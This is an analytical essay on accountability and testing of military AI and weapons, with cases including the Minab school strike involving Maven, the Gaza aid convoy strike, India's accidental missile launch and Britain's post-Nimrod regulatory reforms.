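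Maven was central to the American campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, has described how it merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture. It also identified which unit could best strike each target and suggested munitions and directions of attack. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which ran the war, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to Hudson's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Because that share is so large, Maven's involvement in a mistaken strike is weak evidence of what caused the mistake.

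The error began years before the war. American databases listed the compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the note. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. These details come from Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, as relayed in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

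The officials blamed bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Planners fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users apparently expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. On this account, the AI did not mistake a school for a barracks, and nobody had established that it could perform the check those users expected.

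Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* focuses instead on human review. Reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the day or two before a strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did. Both accounts start from a false record that people failed to question, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. If Semafor is right, more automation during the review might have saved the school.

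Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. So the check was technically possible, but that doesn't prove Palantir had a duty to supply it earlier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

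Anthropic knows less than Palantir. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). This is consistent with the company's limited view of classified networks. No public evidence shows that Claude proposed the school as a target or helped to rank it.

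The US military investigated its own strike on the school. Some personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit it. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that a formal investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members. The investigators were described as independent, but in April they submitted their findings to Central Command, which had carried out the strike. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. That is plausible, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had already told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

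The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Cooper had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "mistakes are made". In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. Other lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

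In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further than the Pentagon has in public, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It judged that American forces had acted recklessly and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission asked to meet American officials but received no reply, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). Without their account, it could compare the target with publicly available images but could not establish what an operator saw on the screen or for how long. The mission has no power to punish anyone, and no disciplinary action or compensation appears to have been announced.

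### The aid convoy in Gaza

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars carrying staff of World Central Kitchen, a food charity, and killed seven people. The Israeli army published a summary of its inquiry four days later. A standing General Staff team investigates such cases, and Yoav Har-Even, a retired general who ran the state-owned arms company Rafael, led this inquiry. He reported to the chief of staff, and the file then went to the Military Advocate General, who decides on prosecutions.

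The inquiry found that officers had wrongly believed there were gunmen in the cars. The convoy's route, which the charity had agreed with the army, had not reached the people directing the strikes, and the drone's camera could not pick out the charity's logo in the dark. The strikes also broke the army's procedures. The army dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three other commanders, including the head of Southern Command. No criminal charges appear to have followed.

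AI is not publicly known to have played a role in choosing the cars. According to the army, people misread drone video and failed to pass on a message. The publication of the Lavender investigation two days after the strike is not evidence that the two are connected. AI could have helped with surveillance earlier that night without anyone outside the army knowing.

Australia sent Mark Binskin, a former chief of its armed forces, to examine the strike because one of the dead, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian. He concluded that the Israeli army had not knowingly attacked the charity and that serious failures to follow procedure had led to the deaths. He reportedly saw the drone video without its audio, which might have recorded why the operators thought they were following gunmen. Binskin got far more access than the UN mission did over Minab, probably because Israel wanted to satisfy a friendly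 government, but Israel still decided what he could examine.

### A missile from India

The Indian case is an accidental missile launch that involved no AI. On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit launched an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and damaged property but killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later, expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance.

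The air force held a court of inquiry, which reported within the service and to the government. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation but did not get one. In August 2022 the air force announced in a few sentences that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. The explanation had changed from a malfunction to human error, and the inquiry's report stayed secret.

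More details became public because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. According to the government, the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box. Sharma argued that he had been trained for maintenance, not operations. If he was right, someone more senior had given him a job the service had not prepared him for. The government had used a power to dismiss officers without a court martial, arguing that the evidence was too sensitive for a trial. This avoided a hearing in which Sharma's lawyers could have questioned the people who designed the procedure and the training.

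### Fewer lawyers and fewer investigators

American military lawyers advise commanders on targets, advise investigators and prosecute offenders. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force and set out to fill the Navy's vacant post. He said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. That September he approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges.

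A defence secretary may choose senior advisers he trusts, and the U.S. Code still forbids officials to interfere with independent advice from the services' top lawyers. But what happened to lawyers the secretary saw as obstacles could now deter their successors from recommending charges over a strike. Reassignments also leave fewer people to take statements and read logs. Neither effect has been measured, and the delay over Minab could have other causes.

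The cuts to civilian-harm staff are better documented. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions for preventing and investigating civilian deaths, including a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and a common database of incidents. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed to eliminate or sharply reduce the centre. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Army then stopped paying for the database, which should have begun operating that October. The plan's steering committee has apparently not met since December 2024. The centre lost about two thirds of its roughly 40 staff, according to its annual report, published by the Department of War (2026).

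Across the department, civilian-harm teams have shrunk to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team has gone from ten to one. Nobody on those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. If a team had seven ten-hour days to review 1,000 planned targets, ten people dividing the work would have 42 minutes for each target, and one person would have about four. Four minutes may be enough to find a school on an online map, but not to compare years of satellite images.

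The database matters more for investigations. In May the commander overseeing the Iran war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned database could have been used to do that. A common record could also show whether several wrong strikes involved the same version of a model. Investigators looking at one strike at a time might treat each as an isolated operator error.

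The programme had problems before the cuts. The inspector general found slow hiring, unreliable tracking of progress and a committee that took until December 2024 to settle who was responsible for each action. Even with full funding, the programme might not have been working properly by February 2026. Some reporting has continued since the cuts, and the Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025 (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*). The vice director of the Joint Staff also maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties. In August a partial restoration was under discussion (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).

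### Does "a human decides" settle it?

Armed forces and suppliers often answer questions about AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This identifies someone to question, but it doesn't show that the person could have decided otherwise.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed people a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its mark and asked whether to fire a missile at it from a simulated drone. After people answered, a robot gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers only about half the time.

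The participants were not trained soldiers, and they had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's assessment. Other experiments had more mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national-security setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its help, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert.

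So people do not always defer to machines, and the conditions of the task seem to matter a great deal. An operator with two minutes, no other source of information and a screen full of confident recommendations is more like one of Holbrook's participants than a civil servant at a desk. Commanders and designers set those conditions, often months before a strike.

Rejecting a machine's advice can kill people too. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. For part of the mission the aircraft's targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital because it seemed to match a verbal description of the target. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted nobody.

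The experiments complicate the operator's legal position, because it is hard to call an operator negligent if most careful people would have accepted the same recommendation. The operator may still take the blame for a system over which they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a court instead accepts that the operator's mistake was reasonable, no one is held to blame unless investigators examine earlier decisions.

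Test records can show investigators whom to question. Suppose realistic trials found that operators rejected 80% of wrong recommendations when they had five minutes to review each one, but only 20% when they had 30 seconds. An operator who missed an obvious error after five minutes would need to explain the mistake. If a commander had set a pace of 120 targets an hour for each operator, which leaves 30 seconds for each target, the commander would need to explain that decision. If nobody ran those trials, investigators should question whoever decided to field the system without them.

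Checking a strike afterwards matters as much as approving it beforehand. Torpey describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a chatbot used by a special operations analyst wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapon components bound for Iran. Boarding the ship would have exposed the error, though with some diplomatic damage. A missile strike can destroy the evidence of the error, so the operator may go on trusting the system that caused it.

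### The official who waived the test

In the Kunduz, aid-convoy and Indian launch cases, the people punished had operated a weapon or commanded those who did. Nobody appears to have lost a job for approving equipment, training or staffing. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but there is a reason to expect this pattern.

An operator's decision comes directly before the explosion. The effect of a waiver is much harder to prove. Suppose an official lets a unit skip 300 trials, and the model has a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters. The trials would have had about a 26% chance of revealing it:

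1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

The official who waived the test can truthfully say that it would probably have found nothing. But if the official waives such tests for ten models with similar faults, the chance that at least one test would have caught a fault is about 95%. Investigators who examine only one strike will not see this cumulative risk.

The inspector general found that by April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals to cut the civilian-harm programme, so there may be none to examine. Officials had still stopped meeting, hiring and paying for the programme. The inspector general asked for a plan to comply with the law from the Pentagon's policy chief, who did not agree that one was needed and whom the inspector general cannot compel. Army Times (2026) reports that a member of Congress told Pentagon leaders "You are in violation of the law right now". To enforce that complaint,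 Congress has to use its control of funding or pass legislation.

Feaver and Kohn's argument that civilians have a right to be wrong relies on voters as the final check. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold back the Minab findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The president's party lost ground, and Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. But voters who disliked the war could not judge whether the cuts to civilian-harm staff, or any missing test of Maven, had contributed to the deaths at the school.

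A British inquiry is an exception to the pattern. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer appointed by the government to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show that it was safe to fly, had been prepared carelessly. He named and criticised ten people at the Ministry of Defence and two companies. None was convicted of a crime, but he had used the signatures to identify the people who produced and accepted the evidence. He could do so because the safety case existed on paper and his terms of reference went beyond the crew and the final flight.

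An American investigator examining a strike aided by AI would need similar terms, and a file showing who waived each check and what risk they accepted. The incident repository under discussion in Congress could hold such files. It would also help to penalise officials who waive a required check without authority or a recorded reason, even if no one dies. Officials who accepted a risk honestly and in writing could then defend their judgement, even if it turned out badly.

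## Do different traditions of civilian control explain the differences in testing?

DOT&E, which is outside the armed services, can read the file on a waived American test because it has a legal right to the Pentagon's test records. Israel has no publicly known office of that kind. Indian officials control approvals but mostly leave the technical evidence to the services and to DRDO, the defence ministry's laboratories.

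Different histories of civilian control are the obvious explanation for the differences in testing. Congress and the president compete to control the American forces, Israel's officers and politicians have long had close ties, and India deliberately kept its generals away from political power. If these traditions determine who tests weapons, reformers will gain little by copying another country's institutions.

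The table marks who ordinarily exercises each power over an AI system meant for combat. Elected leaders could overrule any of the military entries.

| Power | United States | Israel | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Shared: services write requirements, and a civilian oversees thresholds for autonomous weapons | Military: the intelligence directorate | Military: the service that wants the system |
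| Running the tests | Shared: service agencies run trials, and DOT&E approves plans for programmes on its list | Military: intelligence personnel, according to former users | Shared: DRDO first, then the service |
| Seeing the results | Shared: the services, DOT&E and Congress | Military: intelligence commanders and the General Staff | Shared: the service and purchasing officials |
| Stopping or waiving | Mostly civilian: three civilians and one officer approve autonomous weapons, and a civilian can waive their review | Unknown: if officers' accounts are right, someone dropped a check on targets in 2023 | Shared: the service can reject a system, and a council under the minister can waive purchasing rules |
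| Investigating failures | Military | Military | Military |

Differences in tradition cannot explain the last row, which is the same in all three countries. A simpler explanation is that the force that fired has the logs and the witnesses.

Tradition better explains the other rows. A Congress that distrusts the president's appointees has reason to want its own source of test results. India's precautions against coups put civil servants in charge of the paperwork and left the trials to officers. In Israel, where ministers are often former generals, few people in government have had reason to demand an outside tester.

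But with only three countries, an explanation can easily fit by luck. Suppose a researcher rates each country high or low on some factor, and checks whether the ratings match the pattern of strong and weak outside testing. There are 2³ = 8 possible patterns, so a factor with no influence at all has a one in eight chance of matching. If the researcher tries five such factors, the chance that at least one matches is

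1 − (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.49

Adding a fourth country lowers that to about 28%.

Changes within one country are better evidence than differences between countries, because a country's tradition of civilian control stays roughly the same. Israeli officers say the army relaxed its checks on targets within weeks in October 2023. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) by well over half. Tradition can't explain the timing of these changes, though it may explain why nobody prevented them.

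### War, suppliers, secrecy and expertise

War explains the timing in Israel very well. It explains the timing less well in the United States, where Hegseth cut DOT&E nine months before the war on Iran began. The Gaza war also can't explain why Israel had no known outside tester in 2021, when the army was already using AI to find targets. War doesn't always loosen standards, since Britain tightened its military aviation rules in 2010 while its forces were fighting in Afghanistan.

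Dependence on private suppliers mostly determines what each country argues about. The Pentagon argues over contract terms and access to proprietary data, whereas an Israeli intelligence unit that writes its own software has no supplier contract to dispute. Relying on companies does not necessarily weaken outside testing, since the United States relies on them heavily and has the strongest outside tester of the three countries, DOT&E. Buying from companies may even strengthen testing, because someone has to decide whether to accept the product. The link could also be a coincidence, because Congress created DOT&E long before the Pentagon bought language models.

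Secrecy could make the table itself wrong. If a secret civilian team tests the Israeli intelligence directorate's models, several entries in the Israel column should change. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for India, because its defence ministry told Parliament that it still needed test standards and ranges for AI. The United States keeps many results secret but publishes most of its test rules.

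The technical capacity of the civilian ministry best explains how much its formal powers achieve in practice. Indian civil servants can demand a trial report but may not be able to tell what is missing from it. In the United States, DOT&E kept its legal duties in 2025 but has fewer people to perform them. Israel fits this explanation less well. Its Defence Ministry has a research directorate full of engineers, but the officers who described Lavender did not mention those engineers having any part in checking it. Experts also need access to the systems and the authority to use that access.

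Three cases can't fully separate these explanations, because several possible causes occur together in each country. Israel had a long war, heavy secrecy, software built in-house and close ties between officers and officials. The United States has private suppliers, expert civilian testers and fairly open rules. In India, capacity and tradition may not be competing explanations. Mukherjee, the former officer who studied the country's civil-military relations, sees officials' lack of military knowledge as part of the tradition.

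Britain helps separate some of these factors because it has a parliamentary government and a career civil service, as India does, but buys weapons from private companies, as the United States does. Britain and India check military aircraft differently, which suggests that parliamentary tradition does not determine who checks weapons. Britain's military aviation regulator is separate from both the squadrons and the teams that buy aircraft, whereas India's certifier of military aircraft, CEMILAC, is one of DRDO's own laboratories.

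### How a fire led to a regulator

Britain did not always have that separation. The Nimrod fire over Afghanistan in 2006 began when leaking fuel reached an exposed hot pipe. *Speech by The Hon. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave* (2013) called the fire "an accident waiting to happen".

His 2009 review of the disaster found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers", as quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems and the ministry's own project team had written the safety case. It was accepted even though the programme nominally had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ.

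The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. *The Nimrod Review* concluded that the pressure to save money had led to repeated reorganisations, which weakened the airworthiness regime and distracted people from safety.

The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations within two months, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010 under an air marshal. The authority writes the airworthiness rules and audits the people who fly, buy and maintain aircraft. Engineers can contact it without going through their commanders. Named officers at three levels, called duty holders, are personally accountable for risks to life.

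Haddon-Cave asked for protected money and staff, but ministers agreed only in principle. By 2012 the Military Aviation Authority had never reached full strength, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. The armed services also kept the offices that release an aircraft for use, so the authority did not take over every decision to field one.

The speed of the reform fits Avant's theory that a united cabinet can impose a standard quickly once ministers care about it. Britain had a regulator five months after the review, whereas DOT&E did not get its first director until 1985. But under the same system, the British government had earlier put savings first, and it changed its priorities only after 14 people died.

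A disaster followed by an outside inquiry may therefore explain as much of the difference in testing as tradition does. The outside inquiry seems to matter as well as the deaths. The Indian air force investigated itself after shooting down one of its own helicopters in 2019, and no separate regulator appears to have been set up afterwards.

### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain has not created an equivalent regulator for military AI. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, gave most of the work to existing organisations. Its rules apply to every defence project that includes AI. They therefore cover software that ranks targets even if a person makes the final decision, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 can exempt such software from senior review.

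Each use of AI gets a risk rating based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Uses with the two highest ratings go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, who is a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Those with the middle rating go to a department-wide committee, and those with the two lowest stay with the organisation that runs the project, such as the army.

But the rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the truck model wrongly marks 5% of civilian trucks as military. If the project team assumes that operators will catch 90% of those errors, it will estimate a residual rate of 0.5%, but if operators catch only 60%, the actual rate will be 2%. An optimistic assumption about operators could therefore keep the model from reaching the senior officials who ought to see it.

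Other parts of the rules are demanding. Teams must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and the verification data is reserved for a separate team. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The ministry set no general error rate, so each project must define its own targets.

In a cover note, officials called the rules an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. They said teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is candid, but it makes it hard to tell a team that has broken the rules from one still working to meet them.

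Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board sends the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had appointed such officers. The British Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first statements, describes the ministry's practice as being at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and a minority were not yet using AI. All the statements identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main problem.

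The officials' summary also concludes that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. Readers can't check this because the published version gives no count of systems tested, halted or refused. The summary is based on what organisations reported about themselves.

The senior officers make sure that their organisation has people and procedures for developing, testing and certifying AI systems, rather than doing this work themselves. That may suit a large department, but it leaves outsiders unsure who decides. The ministry's own ethics panel noticed a similar problem, and members suggested that published case studies could show who makes decisions besides the senior officers (Ministry of Defence, *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting*, 2025).

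### Is a regulator inside the ministry independent?

The ministry does not appear to have published a second senior officers' report by early December 2026. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026) is newer, but it evaluates safety across defence rather than the safety of AI in particular. The authority is the ministry's internal safety regulator and now includes the aviation regulator.

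Its findings are still a reason for caution about relying on written statements. Inspectors saw that people across defence tended to treat governance work and "expressions of confidence" as effective control of risk, though the inspectors' evidence suggested that neither reliably predicts safe outcomes. They rated safety assurance as "limited", the second lowest of four grades, in five of the eight organisations in their summary table, including the army and the navy.

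The authority can act against the armed services. During the year, its aviation branch halted all crewed flying at one unit. The authority also publicly criticised the ministry, reporting "limited observable collective action" by the senior Defence Safety Committee on the previous year's findings.

That criticism also shows how little the authority can do when senior people don't respond. The authority began the year with 35 open enforcement actions, added 20 and closed 11, which left 44. At that rate, closing them all would take four years even if inspectors found nothing new. The civilian Health and Safety Executive can inspect and censure the ministry but cannot prosecute it.

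The army's Ajax armoured vehicle shows what can happen when a regulator has less power. While Ajax was in early trials, the authority independently certified air and maritime equipment but not land equipment. Officials relied on the manufacturer's noise and vibration calculator, which underestimated crews' exposure. The authority wrote a report on serious safety concerns in May 2020, then retracted it three days later because of doubts about the evidence and a lack of consultation. Soldiers reported possible vibration symptoms that July.

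A later review found that friction between defence agencies had made the safety problems worse. The ministry then created more ways for officials to raise concerns (Markson, 2023, *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*), but these were not enough. Senior officials told Luke Pollard, a defence minister, that Ajax was "demonstrably safe" (UK Defence Journal, *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*). In November 2025, 35 soldiers reported symptoms after an exercise. Pollard said that briefings to ministers had not reflected the full range of risks, and the responsible official was removed from the post (Markson, 2026, *‘Angry is an understatement’*).

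The vehicle may be sound. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, a panel of 51 experts agreed that it is safe if crews operate and maintain it within limits. But ministers had approved it without hearing the warnings.

Comparing British air and land equipment is in some ways a better test than comparing countries. Both come under the same ministry and the same tradition of civilian control, and both depend on private suppliers, so those factors can't explain why air equipment had independent certification and land equipment did not. The comparison is still imperfect, because aviation also has a longer history of accident investigation and stricter reporting habits.

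The British regulator is therefore independent of squadrons and project teams but not of the minister, who issues its charter. This independence is useful when a service hides bad news from civilians, but it offers much less protection when the minister wants to skip the tests.

### Would the reforms work elsewhere?

Legal powers to test have the longest record, and DOT&E has used them to expose faults in weapons from the Sergeant York gun to the Javelin missile. The best argument against relying on a testing law is that the 2025 cuts reduced DOT&E's staff without changing its legal duties. Such a law would also bind a government less tightly in Israel or India than in the United States, because a governing coalition there usually has the parliamentary votes to amend it.

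The halted British flights show that a separate safety regulator can work without a statute. It needn't be slow, since Britain's aviation regulator gave one organisation a special clearance to test and field new small drones quickly. A more serious objection is that such regulators are not set up to protect people whom military AI might mistake for targets. The British authority's charter covers health, safety and environmental protection, so its inspectors are well placed to assess whether a drone will crash into another aircraft, but less so to assess whether its software can distinguish a farmer's truck from a military one.

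A government could easily write a rule extending the remit to foreign civilians, but the work would be hard to staff because all the British senior officers reported a shortage of experts. Even so, one regulator would probably use scarce experts better than 17 organisations that each try to hire their own. A government could start with the few systems that propose targets or attack them.

Legislatures could also hire more engineers. GAO's reports on the Sergeant York and on Pentagon AI projects show what technical staff can find, though India's communications committee learned much just by asking good questions. The British government responded formally to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*.

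But knowing about a fault does not give a legislator the power to stop a system. The Pentagon, for example, was slow to carry out GAO's advice on its test policies. Legislators can also lose their experts, as Congress did when it stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Technical staff are therefore most useful where the legislature also controls money, as Congress does, and is willing to withhold it.

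Publishing waivers would be the cheapest of these reforms, but it could reveal to an enemy which drone never completed its trials in dust. The British safety authority's reporting is a partial model for limiting that risk. The authority publishes the number of its enforcement actions, and it reported the halt in flying without naming the unit. It reports on the nuclear organisation at a higher level of classification. A ministry could likewise publish how many tests it waived, the broad kinds of system involved and the seniority of the officials who approved the waivers, and give the details to legislators with security clearance.

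Officials could still avoid publicity by classifying a weapon as exempt or quietly dropping a check instead of recording a waiver. There is little evidence yet on whether disclosure deters this, since Congress has only recently begun to require reports of waivers for autonomous weapons. At a minimum, a ministry would also have to publish the number of completed tests. If it fields 40 systems and reports three waivers without that number, readers can't tell whether the other 37 passed their tests or were never tested.
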